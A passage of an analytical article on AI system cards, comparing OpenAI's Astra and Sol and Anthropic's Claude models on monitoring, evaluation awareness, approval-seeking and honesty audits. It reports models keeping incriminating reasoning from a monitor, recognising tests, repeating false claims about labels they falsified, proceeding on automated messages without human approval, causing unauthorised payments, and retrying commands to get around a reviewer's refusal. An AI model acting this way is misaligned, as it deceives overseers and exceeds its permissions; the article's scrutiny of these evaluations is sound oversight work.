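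The monitor judged misconduct from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misconduct that was harder to detect. Astra's greater awareness of being tested could also explain some of the drop. When OpenAI left out tasks on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the method can exclude only awareness that the models put into words. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the apparent improvements in behaviour may be warning signs.

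For similar reasons, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misconduct in its own tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples at maximum effort. It also sometimes answered follow-up questions by repeating false claims or withholding corrections to labels it had falsified earlier. A model asked about its past actions can therefore give a false or incomplete answer even when the relevant information is in the conversation.

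### When Astra has to ask a person

The card also reports how often models in simulated workplaces caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments or data leaks. When OpenAI gave the models a policy specifying when to get the user's approval, the rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The policy helped Sol, the older model, far more, perhaps because Astra's training had already taught it to be careful with consequential actions.

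A request for approval doesn't protect anyone if the model proceeds without an answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra tried to ask for permission for certain actions 81% of the time, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it had recognized in its reasoning that the messages were automated. A program that blocks the action until a person replies would be safer than relying on the model to wait.

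In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, when an agent wants to run certain commands outside its restricted workspace, a second model reviews them and can refuse. The agent therefore doesn't make the final decision on its own commands, but the reviewer is also a language model and may share the agent's blind spots. In a test at maximum effort, Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while Astra never did.

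### What Anthropic reports about Claude

WERSM's *Claude Opus 4.8 Comes With Honesty As Its Killer Feature* quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code "pass unremarked". The model may not have become four times better at detecting flaws, since the same ratio would result if it wrote half as many flawed programs and left half as large a share of the flaws unmentioned. Comparing the two models' false-accept rates on flawed code would distinguish between these explanations.

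More checking isn't always useful, because a model can spend effort rechecking work without finding anything to correct. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic listed unproductive self-verification among that model's weaknesses in biology.

In system cards, "calibration" can mean how well a response fits the situation rather than how accurate the model's confidence is. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports better "timing and calibration" in how the model engages with potentially harmful requests.

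Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks and to impossible ones, which are useful here because an honest model has to admit that it failed. The company says the testing still has limits. A good score on a broad audit also doesn't show how often the model detects its own errors.

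Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 cites outside testing to support its conclusions about the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out some of that testing over ten business days. METR states that its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment properties, so its work doesn't independently confirm the audit's results on honesty.
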